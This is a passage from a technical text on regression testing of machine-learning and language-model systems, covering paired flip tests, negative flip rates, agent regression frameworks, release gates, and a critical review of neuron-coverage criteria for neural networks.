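prompts. With the same prompts on both versions, the number depends on the flip rate. If 10% of prompts flip, about 310 are enough, and if 7% flip, about 220. The saving comes from differences in prompt difficulty, which largely cancel out in a paired comparison. Analysing the 1,000 paired results above as if they came from separate samples would give a p-value of about 15%, and the team might dismiss the fall as noise.

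Kübler and colleagues used the paired test to check compressed models, which store or process their numbers with fewer bits. One 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B flipped 8.7% of results with no loss of accuracy. Another, which compressed the attention step and its cache, flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, with a p-value of about 0.00002. Under a rule that blocks any version with many flips, both would have had the same outcome.

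Kübler and colleagues also say in their abstract that the method can confidently detect a loss of 0.3 points. The evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a 70-billion-parameter model for which the smallest p-value from three tests was 2.5%. They flag a model if any of the three p-values falls below 5%, and they acknowledge that this rule could raise false alarms up to 15% of the time.

One suggestion is to remove prompts that never flip, because they lengthen the test without helping the comparison. When the original model was run ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, the results for 5,604 questions never changed. Removing those questions cut the test set to little more than half its size, but it still contained 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed models caused. Removing stable prompts is reasonable for small changes such as compression, but it is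 riskier when a different model replaces the old one, because the new model may fail on prompts that the old one always passed.

### New failures behind an equal average

A new version can have the same accuracy as the old one and still break things that used to work. Machine learning researchers call a change from right to wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of test examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong:

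$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \ne y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i]$$

The new error rate equals the old one plus the negative flip rate minus the rate of flips in the other direction. If both flip rates are 6%, the error rate stays the same, but the new version introduces failures on 6% of the examples. Improvements on other examples do little to help users who rely on the ones that now fail.

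A model with few errors can't have many negative flips, which makes it hard to compare updates of good and bad models. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate. In the example with 1,000 prompts, 60 of the new version's 120 errors are negative flips, so the ratio is 50%. The paper interprets this ratio as the share of errors that keeping the old model would have avoided. If the model samples its answers, the ratio overestimates that share, because the old version would have made some of those errors on another run.

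*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes the same problem for robustness, where an update makes a model vulnerable to deliberate manipulation of inputs on which the old version was robust. A test set of unmanipulated inputs wouldn't reveal this.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, looked for new failures in five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023. They asked each model to classify 1,000 online comments and 174 GitHub discussions as toxic or not, using four prompts, and treated every pair of models as a possible update. On average, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, at least one previously correct prediction became wrong.

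They expected the new failures to be borderline cases, so they also ran each input 20 times at temperature 0.7. In 63.8% of the new failures, the model gave the same answer all 20 times. Kübler and colleagues suggest removing prompts on which a model always gives the same answer, but doing so could have hidden most of these regressions.

### Judging groups of related prompts

Ma and colleagues propose testing slices, which are groups of related inputs, and failing a slice if its score drops by more than a set threshold. They conclude that neither single prompts nor the overall average makes a good regression test, because single predictions flip too often for a developer to investigate each one and the average doesn't show what has gone wrong.

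In the GitHub data, 90% of the new failures were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. So the updates made the models miss more toxicity, a specific problem a developer can work on. Politics had triggered 25.7% of all the toxic discussions but 33.3% of the toxic discussions with new failures. The data included only 74 toxic discussions, so that smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

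These slices came from labels that other researchers had added by hand, and most test sets don't have such labels. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) automate the grouping for an agent that repairs bugs. They tested it on 500 reported issues from 12 open-source Python projects, counting a repair as successful if it passed all of the issue's tests.

CASPER first runs the old version on every issue and calculates ten numbers from each log, such as the share of steps the agent spent on testing, how often those tests failed, and how concentrated its edits were in one file. An evolutionary search then divides the issues into slices of at least five issues each. It starts with random divisions, moves or swaps issues between slices, combines parts of different divisions, and keeps the best divisions. In a good division, issues in the same slice mostly share the same outcome and produced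 similar behaviour, and the slices differ clearly from one another.

On average, 97% to 98% of the issues in a CASPER slice had the same outcome, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods. The comparison favours CASPER because only its search had access to the outcomes. Because the slices group issues by how the agent behaved, they don't come with descriptions like "toxicity aimed at code", and a developer still has to work out what the issues in each slice have in common.

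To rank the slices after a change, CASPER runs one to four issues from each on the new version. A classifier trained on earlier changes predicts whether each slice got worse, got better or stayed the same. CASPER puts the slices classified as worse at the top, ordered by how much the agent's behaviour changed in ways that predict success or failure.

Muse and colleagues tried this on four changes:

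| Change | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Slices with more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First edit of the prompt | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second edit of the prompt | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Even when the share of solved issues rose by almost 25 points, a fifth of the slices had more failures than before.

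Some of those slices may not have regressed. Muse and colleagues count even one additional failure as a regression, and they don't compare two runs of the old version. CASPER makes this worse by building slices from issues that all succeeded in one run, because some of those successes were lucky. A slice of ten such issues, each with a true pass rate of 97%, has a 26% chance of at least one failure when the same version runs again. Greedy decoding reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it.

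The ranking beat a random order in every test. Muse and colleagues plotted the share of worsened slices found as a tester works down the list, and measured the area under the curve. When they ran one issue from each slice, the area was 8% to 34% larger than for a random order, and when they ran four, it was 37% to 46% larger. But running four issues from each of 52 slices requires 208 of the 500 issues, more than 40% of a full test. They also discarded slices before scoring the rankings until half of the remaining ones had worsened, which makes the task easier than finding 7 worsened slices among 52.

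### False alarms from checking many slices

Testing many slices, like running many tests, makes false alarms more likely. If a team tests 50 slices of an unchanged model at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 92%. With the Holm–Bonferroni correction, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.1% to be significant, so a slice with ten flips would be flagged only if all ten went from right to wrong. The typical CASPER slice has only five to eight issues, so it could never reach a p-value that low with one run of each issue.

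Kübler and colleagues offer an alternative, which they use for whole benchmarks. For each group, they calculate

$$z_i = \frac{b_i - c_i}{\sqrt{b_i + c_i}}$$

and take the largest value. They then replace every flip with a coin toss many times over, recalculate the largest value each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the real one. This gives a single p-value for the worst group that already allows for the number of groups. In one compressed model, accuracy over all benchmarks had hardly changed (a p-value of 21%), but the test of the worst benchmark gave 1.4%. It works best when a change damages one area, while pooling all the flips works best when the damage is spread out.

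A team can also use the first round to find the slices that look worst, then collect new prompts of the same kind and retest only those slices. Testing five slices instead of 50 requires a much milder correction for multiple comparisons, and the new results avoid the bias from having picked the worst slices.

### AgentAssay and its guarantees

An agent that takes many steps costs more to run than a classifier, so repeated tests soon become expensive. AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's framework for testing agents, tries to keep the statistics while cutting the number of runs. When it compares the pass rates of an old and a new version, its three verdicts work as follows:

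- **Fail** if the p-value is below 5% and the observed pass rate has fallen by at least a chosen amount $\delta$.
- **Pass** if the difference isn't significant and the test had enough runs to detect a fall of $\delta$.
- **Inconclusive** in all other cases.

The condition on passing is sensible, because a test with five runs hardly ever finds a significant difference. For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, Bhardwaj's formula for the number of runs of each version is

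$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,[p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}}) + p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})]}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 215 runs of each version. Bhardwaj mostly uses 100, which is enough to check one version against a fixed requirement, but when two versions are measured and compared, it detects this fall only about 64% of the time. For routine checks, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs and says this is adequate for a fall of 15 points. But with 30 runs of each version, a fall from 90% to 75% would produce a significant result less than half the time.

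When the true fall is exactly $\delta$, $n$ runs give a "fail" verdict close to 50% of the time, not at least 90% as Bhardwaj claims. This is because the verdict also requires the observed fall to be at least $\delta$, and chance makes the observed fall smaller than the true one about half the time. A team can fix this by requiring a smaller observed fall, or by planning enough runs to detect a fall well above $\delta$.

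**Saving tokens.** Besides stopping early when the evidence is clear, AgentAssay uses more of the information in each run. It summarises a run as a fingerprint of 14 numbers, which describe things like the tools the agent used, the number of steps, the length of the output, errors and cost. Hotelling's $T^2$ test then compares the average fingerprints $\bar{f}$ of the two versions:

$$T^2 = \frac{n_{\text{old}}\,n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}}}\,(\bar{f}_{\text{old}}-\bar{f}_{\text{new}})^\top S^{-1}(\bar{f}_{\text{old}}-\bar{f}_{\text{new}})$$

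Here $S$ describes how much the 14 numbers vary between runs and how they vary together, so a difference counts for more in a number that is usually stable. AgentAssay can also choose the number of runs from a short calibration, reuse stored logs, use a cheaper model for some runs, and start the sequential test from earlier results.

Bhardwaj tested these methods on four models and three simple tasks:

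| Method | New runs per check | Cost per check | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Early stopping | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Early stopping and fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| Full system with stored logs | 0 | $0.000 | 94% |

The 86% in the last column is how often the fingerprint test reported some difference in behaviour, not how often it detected a regression. Bhardwaj introduced no faults and the pass rate stayed at 100%, so the first two methods had no drop to detect. Without a comparison of the old version with itself, we can't tell how many of the fingerprint test's reports were false alarms. The test would also report a difference if an agent reached the same answer in fewer steps.

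The cost of zero is just as misleading for this purpose. Stored logs can supply the old version's results, but, as Bhardwaj notes, they can't contain runs of a version that has never run. The agents also averaged only 106 to 561 tokens per run, so the results don't show how the methods perform on long tasks, which are more expensive.

AgentAssay includes mutation testing, in which a tester damages a system on purpose and checks whether the tests detect the damage. For an agent, this can mean deleting an instruction, removing a tool or swapping in an older model. Running the regression test on these damaged versions would give a real detection rate, and running it on two copies of the same version would give the false-alarm rate. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation.

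The statistics assume that runs are independent and that the pass rate stays the same during the test. Bhardwaj names several ways these assumptions can fail. A provider may return a stored answer, in which case 50 runs give no more information than one, or it may update the model halfway through the test. Varying the seeds helps with stored answers, and alternating between runs of the old and new versions spreads any disturbance over both.

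The guarantee for starting from earlier results requires a stronger assumption, that the new version's pass rate is within $\delta/2$ of the old one's. This assumes there is no large regression, which is what the test is supposed to check. It is safer to use earlier results only to plan the number of runs.

### Hosted models that change without notice

A company that uses another company's model over the internet may get a new version without changing anything. According to Ma and colleagues, OpenAI had updated the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo twice by November 2023 in ways that developers couldn't see. In their comparison of two dated versions on the online comments, accuracy with a simple instruction fell from 76.7% to 67.1%, while accuracy with two worked examples in the prompt rose from 73.3% to 77.4%, which reversed the ranking of the two prompts. They therefore recommend recording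 the prompt and model versions together and retesting old prompts after an update.

Providers often offer dated versions that stay fixed, and a team should use one if it can. Providers eventually withdraw these versions too, so the team should run its test set several times while the old version is still available and store every output. Without those outputs, it can't compare the new version with the old one or estimate the background rate of differences between runs of the same version.

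To notice a silent update, a team can run a fixed set of prompts every day. Testing each day at the 5% level would cause about 18 false alarms a year. A cumulative sum, which Bhardwaj mentions as a basis for monitoring agents in use, avoids most of them. If $x_t$ is the number of failures on day $t$, the team tracks

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and investigates when $S_t$ reaches a limit. Suppose 10 of 200 prompts usually fail, $k$ is 13 and the limit is 12. One bad day with 17 failures raises the sum by only 4, and it soon returns to zero. If 17 failures become normal, the sum reaches the limit in three days.

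### Deciding what blocks a release

A release gate turns test results into a decision. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes one for a marketing assistant made of several agents. A build goes ahead if it meets all of these requirements:

- at least 80% of tasks succeed
- at least 90% of multi-step research tasks keep their context
- 95% of responses arrive within 15 seconds
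- at least 95% of safety tests pass
- at least 80% of answers that need sources cite them

The gate rejects a build if any measure falls below 70% of its requirement. If a measure falls short by less than that, the gate holds the build for engineers to examine. Over 38 test runs, it rejected two builds, both for missing sources.

This gate is easy to understand, but it checks only for minimum quality, so it can miss regressions. Task success was normally 92% to 95%, so a build could drop to 81% and still go ahead. The gate also ignores the margin of error in the measured percentages. Because the same 70% rule applies to safety, a build that fails 30% of its safety tests is only held, which seems too lenient for an automatic rule.

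A language model judged 60 of the responses and agreed with the gate only slightly more often than chance (0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Maiorano explains that the judge saw only the text, so it missed slow responses and requests that went to the wrong agent. But it caught poor content that the gate had missed, so a gate needs both kinds of check.

Bhardwaj's gate sends inconclusive results to a person. That works for a few tests, but in a large suite most small comparisons are inconclusive, and people will soon start approving them without looking. It is better to decide in advance which results call for more runs:

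| Blocks the release | Triggers more runs | Goes in the log |
|---|---|---|
| A failure in something that ordinary code should guarantee | A loss whose interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable values | Single flips, if their number matches the background rate |
| A serious harm that a person has confirmed | A slice that looks worse for the first time | Different wording with the same verdict |
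| An overall loss that is clearly larger than the team accepts | A failure on an important prompt that the old version always passed | A changed fingerprint with the same pass rate |
| A slice that is worse again on fresh prompts | A safety failure that only an automatic judge has reported | Improvements |

To use the table, the team must state how much loss it accepts. If it accepts up to 1 point, the result of 60 flips against 40 belongs in the middle column, because the loss could be from almost nothing to 4 points.

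Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. If ten releases each lose half a point, every one of them might pass, but the total loss is 5 points. The team should therefore also compare each candidate with the saved results of an older version that stays fixed as a reference.

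## Measuring coverage by code and by neurons

A release gate is triggered only by failures on prompts in the test set, so a team also needs to know what its tests have left out. For the tax function, code coverage showed some of what was missing. If no test had run `return 0`, the programmer knew to add one with a low income. Code coverage doesn't reveal such gaps in the tests of a neural network.

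### Why every input runs the same code

With NumPy, a Python library for arithmetic on arrays, a whole layer of a network fits in one line:

```python
def layer(x, W, b):
    return np.maximum(0, W @ x + b)
```

`W @ x` multiplies the input by the layer's weights, and `np.maximum` applies ReLU to every neuron's result. Any input executes this line, so the first test brings the function to 100% line coverage. Writing ReLU with an `if` would hardly help, because all the neurons would share that `if`. A single input usually makes some of their sums positive and others negative, so one test would usually cover both branches.

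*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for line coverage and compared the two on 15 networks. The networks recognised digits, classified photos, steered a car, or detected malicious PDF files and Android apps. Ten random test inputs per network gave 100% line coverage of the Python code for all 15, and for most of them a single input was enough. On the same ten inputs, neuron coverage never exceeded 33.1%, and it was 0.3% for the largest network, which had 94,059 neurons.

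The experiment shows that code coverage is useless for judging how well tests exercise a network, but not that neuron coverage is any better. Neuron coverage stayed low after ten inputs, but so would the share of all possible images that a team has tried, and nobody would use that share to plan tests.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Neuron coverage treats each neuron a little like a line of code. A test input covers a neuron if it drives the neuron's activation above a chosen threshold $t$. For a set $T$ of test inputs and a set $N$ of neurons, where $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$,

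$$\text{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : a_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and three test inputs give these activations:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Input B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Input C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

At a threshold of 0, input A alone covers neurons 1, 2 and 4, which gives 75% coverage, and B and C add nothing. At a threshold of 0.5, A covers only neuron 1 and B adds neuron 4, which gives 50%. C adds nothing at either threshold, although its activations are quite different from those of A and B.

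Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 when comparing neuron coverage with code coverage. Layers can have very different output ranges, so where necessary they rescaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1. The strongest neuron in a rescaled layer always has the value 1, even if the whole layer hardly responds to the input.

The measure is based on the idea that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input. As evidence, Pei and colleagues compared pairs of digit images in a network with 268 neurons, about 84 of which were active for a typical image. Two images of the same digit had 74.2 active neurons in common on average, and two images of different digits had 45.9. Which neurons are active therefore depends on what the image shows, but this doesn't establish that each neuron represents only one thing. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron doesn't always match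 a particular object or property. One neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts.

### Recording how strongly neurons respond

DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, looks more closely at each neuron's activations. A tester first runs the training data through the network and notes the lowest and highest activation of every neuron, $\text{low}_n$ and $\text{high}_n$. *k*-multisection coverage divides the range between them into $k$ equal sections, $S^n_1$ to $S^n_k$, and counts the sections that the tests reach:

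$$\text{KMNC} = \frac{1}{k|N|}\sum_{n \in N} |\{m : a_n(x) \in S^n_m \text{ for some } x \in T\}|$$

If all four neurons in the example ranged from 0 to 1 in training and $k$ is 4, the three inputs reach 9 of the 16 sections, or 56%. Input C is no longer redundant, because it reaches three sections that A and B missed. But full coverage takes more tests, because an input puts each neuron in only one section. With $k = 1{,}000$, a team needs at least 1,000 inputs.

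Boundary coverage looks outside the training range. It counts the neurons that some test drives above their highest training value and those that some test drives below their lowest:

$$\text{NBC} = \frac{|\{n : a_n(x) > \text{high}_n \text{ for some } x \in T\}| + |\{n : a_n(x) < \text{low}_n \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{2|N|}$$

Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the neurons that exceed their training maximum and divides by $|N|$. The three inputs in the example score 0% on both measures. A fourth input that drove neuron 2 to 1.3 would raise boundary coverage to 12.5% and strong neuron activation coverage to 25%. A ReLU neuron can't output less than zero, so if each neuron output zero on at least one training example, boundary coverage can't exceed 50%.

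Top-*k* coverage counts the neurons that have been among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one test:

$$\text{TKNC} = \frac{1}{|N|}\left|\bigcup_{x \in T}\bigcup_{l} \text{top}_k(x,l)\right|$$

Here $\text{top}_k(x,l)$ is the set of the $k$ most active neurons in layer $l$ for input $x$. With $k = 1$, coverage in the example is 50%, since neuron 1 is the most active for input A and neuron 4 for the other two inputs. Top-*k* coverage needs neither a threshold nor training data, but the tester has to choose $k$.

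### Pairs of neurons and distance from the training data

All these criteria measure neurons separately or compare them within one layer. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), a standard for safety-critical software, suggests a way to test how one layer affects the next. Suppose the tax applies only to residents, so the program contains `if income > 10000 and resident`. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. Three tests are enough: one where both conditions are true, one where only the income condition is false, and one where only the residence condition is false.

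*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts this idea by treating the neurons of one layer as conditions and each neuron of the next layer as a decision. Let $s_{l,i}(x)$ record whether neuron $i$ of layer $l$ is on or off for input $x$. In the version called sign-sign coverage, two tests $x_1$ and $x_2$ cover the pair of neurons $i$ and $j$ if

$$s_{l,i}(x_1) \ne s_{l,i}(x_2), \qquad s_{l+1,j}(x_1) \ne s_{l+1,j}(x_2), \qquad s_{l,h}(x_1) = s_{l,h}(x_2) \text{ for all } h \ne i$$

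*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the aim is to test how simpler features affect a more complex one, not only whether each feature appears. Three variants replace one or both of the on-off changes with a large enough change in activation.

This requirement is hard to meet because two layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million pairs, and two ordinary images seldom differ in the state of exactly one neuron. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), Usman, Sun and colleagues made it manageable by using groups of neurons instead of single ones. Even so, 10,000 test images reached only 5.8% sign-sign coverage on one small digit network. The most lenient variant, which accepts a change in activation for both neurons, reached 100% coverage with the same images.

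Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, compares each test with the training data. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the list of activations that input $x$ produces in a chosen set of neurons. Among the training examples in the class that the network predicts for $x$, let $x_a$ be the one with the closest activations. Then let $x_b$ be the training example from any other class that is closest to $x_a$. The distance-based version is

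$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert \alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert \alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b) \rVert}$$

If a new image is 2 units from its nearest training example and that example is 4 units from the nearest example of another class, the image's surprise is 2/4 = 0.5. A value near zero means that the training set contains a very similar example. A second version estimates the density of training activations around $\alpha(x)$ and takes its negative logarithm.

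These values describe single inputs. To get a coverage score for a whole test set, the tester chooses an upper limit, divides the range below it into equal buckets, and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one test. A high score means the tests range from familiar to strange. But a very surprising input may be a picture of noise that no user would send, and a higher limit adds more buckets for such inputs.

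### Too easy to fill or impossible to fill

The threshold alone can change neuron coverage from nearly complete to poor. Usman and colleagues measured it with the standard 10,000-image test sets, using handwritten digits for the two LeNet networks and small colour photos for ResNet20:

| Threshold | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 86% | 100% |
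| 0.5 | 31% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 67% | 14% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the tests of ResNet20 look far more thorough than those of LeNet-5, but at 0.75 they look far less thorough. A company that required 80% coverage could accept or reject the same tests by changing the threshold, which has no correct value.

At low thresholds, neuron coverage also approaches 100% too easily. As few as 25 random digit images can be enough. Usman and colleagues got 100% at a threshold of zero with 800 images of a single digit, the same as with 800 images of all ten digits. Most of the other criteria they tried, including *k*-multisection, top-*k* and boundary coverage, did rise as they added digits.

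This problem is probably worse for language models. Most of their neurons compute a new activation for every token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives each of these neurons 1,000 chances to cross the threshold.

A tester could avoid this by recording which neurons are on and which are off together, and counting each combination as a separate case. In the example, four neurons have 16 possible patterns, and at a threshold of 0.5 the three inputs produce three of them. But 100 neurons have

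$$2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

patterns. A million tests would cover at most one in $10^{24}$. Many of the patterns may be impossible, but there is no practical way to list the ones that aren't. Almost any two inputs will differ in at least one neuron, so almost every new input counts as new behaviour, and the measure can't distinguish a valuable test from a trivial variation on an old one.

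A useful measure has to lie between these extremes. It should rise when a test makes the network behave in a new way and hardly move when a test nearly repeats an old one. There must be few enough cases for a team to cover a good share of them, and the team should be able to tell from a missing case what kind of input to try. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, add some formal requirements from ordinary software testing. Adding a test should never lower the score, the order of the tests shouldn't matter, and the score should have a known maximum so that a team can tell when to stop.

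### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Even a well-behaved coverage score is of little use to a tester unless it is related to faults. Most studies of this relationship use adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make the network give a wrong answer.

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) added a term that rewarded neuron coverage to a standard attack called projected gradient descent. The attack keeps the network's weights fixed and repeatedly changes the image's pixels in the direction that increases the loss. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) report in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that the extra term made the attack worse at producing adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues add that raising coverage could make the images less natural, and that coverage correlated negatively with fault detection in some cases.

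This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experiment changed coverage deliberately. But an attack limited to small changes in an image has to divide them between two goals, so even a useful second goal might have weakened it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against rewarding neuron coverage during an attack than against measuring it afterwards.

For *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues trained 25 image classifiers, then retrained each one with adversarial examples, once for each of three attacks, which gave 100 models in all. They calculated 25 measures for the models, including eight kinds of coverage and two measures of robustness. One of the robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates the size below which no change to an image can alter its predicted class.

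The comparison used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, $\tau$ was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the two measures rank nearly two thirds of pairs in opposite orders. Only strong neuron activation coverage correlated positively with robustness, and the correlation was weak and appeared on only one of the two datasets.

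For each dataset, Dong and colleagues calculated every model's coverage with the same standard test images. They found that a network isn't more robust when those images activate more of its neurons. Testers, however, need to know whether a test set with higher coverage finds more faults in a given network, and a comparison between models doesn't answer that.

Their analysis of retraining is more relevant. They measured how much the adversarial examples increased the test set's coverage and how much training on them improved the model's robustness. Larger gains in coverage weren't associated with larger gains in robustness for any criterion. For top-*k* coverage on the small photos, the correlation was negative.

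**Retraining on chosen failures.** Yang and colleagues came closer to what a tester does when they repeated and extended an earlier study by Yan and colleagues, using four image datasets. They randomly rotated, blurred, brightened or otherwise changed training images and kept the ones that the network then misclassified. They retrained networks separately on the failures that raised coverage and on those that didn't, then compared the results on 11 measures of quality, most of which concern adversarial examples.

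The networks trained on coverage-raising failures weren't significantly better on any of the 11 measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. Yang and colleagues conclude that such failures are no more effective for improving a model. That slightly overstates the result, since a test can miss a real but modest difference, although a strong advantage would probably have shown up.

They also found that gradient-based attacks caused significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter, a program that uses coverage to choose its image changes. But the two methods exposed different weaknesses, and retraining on the failures found by one didn't repair those found by the other. This is a reason to use several sources of tests, but it doesn't necessarily support using coverage, because DeepHunter also makes changes that the attacks can't, such as rotations. When Yang and colleagues limited DeepHunter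 to the kinds of change that gradient-based attacks can make, training against those attacks still didn't repair the failures it found, so rotation and blur don't fully explain the difference between the methods.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on coverage and summarises 19 empirical studies. One of those studies, by Yan and colleagues (2024), kept all test sets the same size, which is important because a larger set tends to activate more neurons and contain more failures. When they increased the share of adversarial examples, surprise coverage rose, but criteria based directly on neuron outputs did not rise with it. When they increased the number of classes in the test set, neuron coverage and *k*-multisection coverage rose, while surprise coverage changed little.

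A criterion can therefore track variety but not faults. Guo and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion, and that Li and colleagues (2019) found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and errors on natural images. Zhou and colleagues (2025) found some correlations with faults, but these varied with the test set size, the dataset and the kind of fault check.

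Nearly all this evidence comes from image classifiers. LeNet, a family of small networks for recognizing digits, appears in 50 of the surveyed papers, and two other families of image networks appear in 44 and 41. Guo and colleagues write that coverage for language models such as the GPT series is largely unexplored.

### A criterion without thresholds

NeuraL Coverage (NLC), from 2023, tries to avoid the arbitrary thresholds and to take account of how neurons work together. It uses covariance, which is large when two neurons' activations tend to rise and fall together. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely its activations spread. For each layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, NLC averages the absolute covariances of all pairs, and then it adds up the layers:

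$$\text{NLC} = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\mathrm{cov}(a_{l,i},\,a_{l,j})|$$

NLC did better than the older criteria in its designers' experiments. In a critical review, Kim and colleagues argue that it doesn't qualify as a coverage criterion.

Their simplest objection involves only one neuron. Two tests with activations of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger test set gets a lower score. NLC's designers noticed this problem, so they update the score only when a test raises it. But the score then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with 10 and −10 gives 100, and the program ignores the other two tests. Starting with 5 and −5 gives 25, and adding 10 and −10 raises it only to 62.5.

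Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the same test images 20 times for each of six combinations of network and dataset. The lowest score was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest on a set of small photos, and 7.5% to 10.4% below it on ImageNet. A team could mistake a change of that size for a real difference between two test sets.

The sum over layers is also a problem because the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case. A score meant to describe the whole network therefore mostly described one layer. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting each layer separately. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

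The review also questions the comparison in which NLC beat its rivals. NLC's designers ranked several test sets in advance and checked which criteria reproduced the ranking. For example, they assumed that 10,000 ordinary test images should score higher than 1,000 images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers. Kim and colleagues reply that the altered images lie closer to the boundary between two answers, where they may reveal faults that ordinary images miss.

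They checked this with 101 mutants, which are networks into which they had introduced typical developer mistakes. The ordinary images detected 44 of the mutants and the altered images 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that they must be worse.

Kim and colleagues also argue that coverage differs from fault detection. A test set of only strange cases may find many faults and still leave most normal behaviour untested. This argument also weakens some of the evidence against the older criteria, because a measure of breadth needn't respond to adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues recommend evaluating criteria on a wider range of faults, including real mistakes by developers. Until someone does that on a larger scale, the argument could explain coverage's poor results, but it doesn't show that coverage is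 useful.

### What newer criteria and narrower uses can answer

One objection to neuron coverage is that a neuron can be active without affecting the answer. *Neuron path coverage* (2022) addresses this by tracing the network's decision backwards, layer by layer, to find the neurons that contributed most. It joins these neurons into paths and measures how many of the paths the tests cover. This is closer to path coverage in ordinary code, and it accounts for how neurons in different layers work together. But the tester still has to choose settings. The method also builds its paths separately for each class in the training data, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that writes text.

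Layer-wise criteria such as NLC need no threshold and capture relations between neurons, but NLC lacks the simple counting that makes a coverage score easy to use. Kim and colleagues think there might be a continuous measure that never falls as tests are added and does not depend on their order, for example one based on the volume that the tests span. They expect it to require a lot of computation and to be hard to express as a percentage.

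A more modest defence is that coverage can help to make tests varied even if it doesn't predict faults. Pei and colleagues tested this with a program that alters digit images until similar networks disagree about them. They ran it three times on 2,000 starting images, with and without a reward for activating new neurons:

| Run | Average change without the reward | Average change with it | Disagreements without the reward | Disagreements with it |
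|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 | 283.3 | 871 | 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 | 253.2 | 789 | 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 | 182.7 | 734 | 658 |

The reward raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, but the images changed by 7% to 30% more. The program also found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements between networks. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile because many disagreements are minor variations with the same cause.

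Their measure of variety is weak, however. It adds up how much each pixel differs from the starting image, which measures how much an image changed but not how much the new images differ from one another. A large change may also just make a digit harder to read, which fits the concern about unnatural images. Still, this use of coverage avoids the most serious objection. A program that generates inputs needs only a rough signal that it has found something new, so it doesn't matter whether 70% coverage is good or bad. A team that only wants variety can also measure it on the inputs, without looking inside the network.

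Coverage may also help a team decide which unlabelled inputs people should check first, but the evidence conflicts. Guo and colleagues cite two comparisons in which selecting inputs by the network's uncertainty worked better than selecting them by coverage. In a third, by Wang and colleagues, distance-based surprise coverage worked better than the uncertainty measures.

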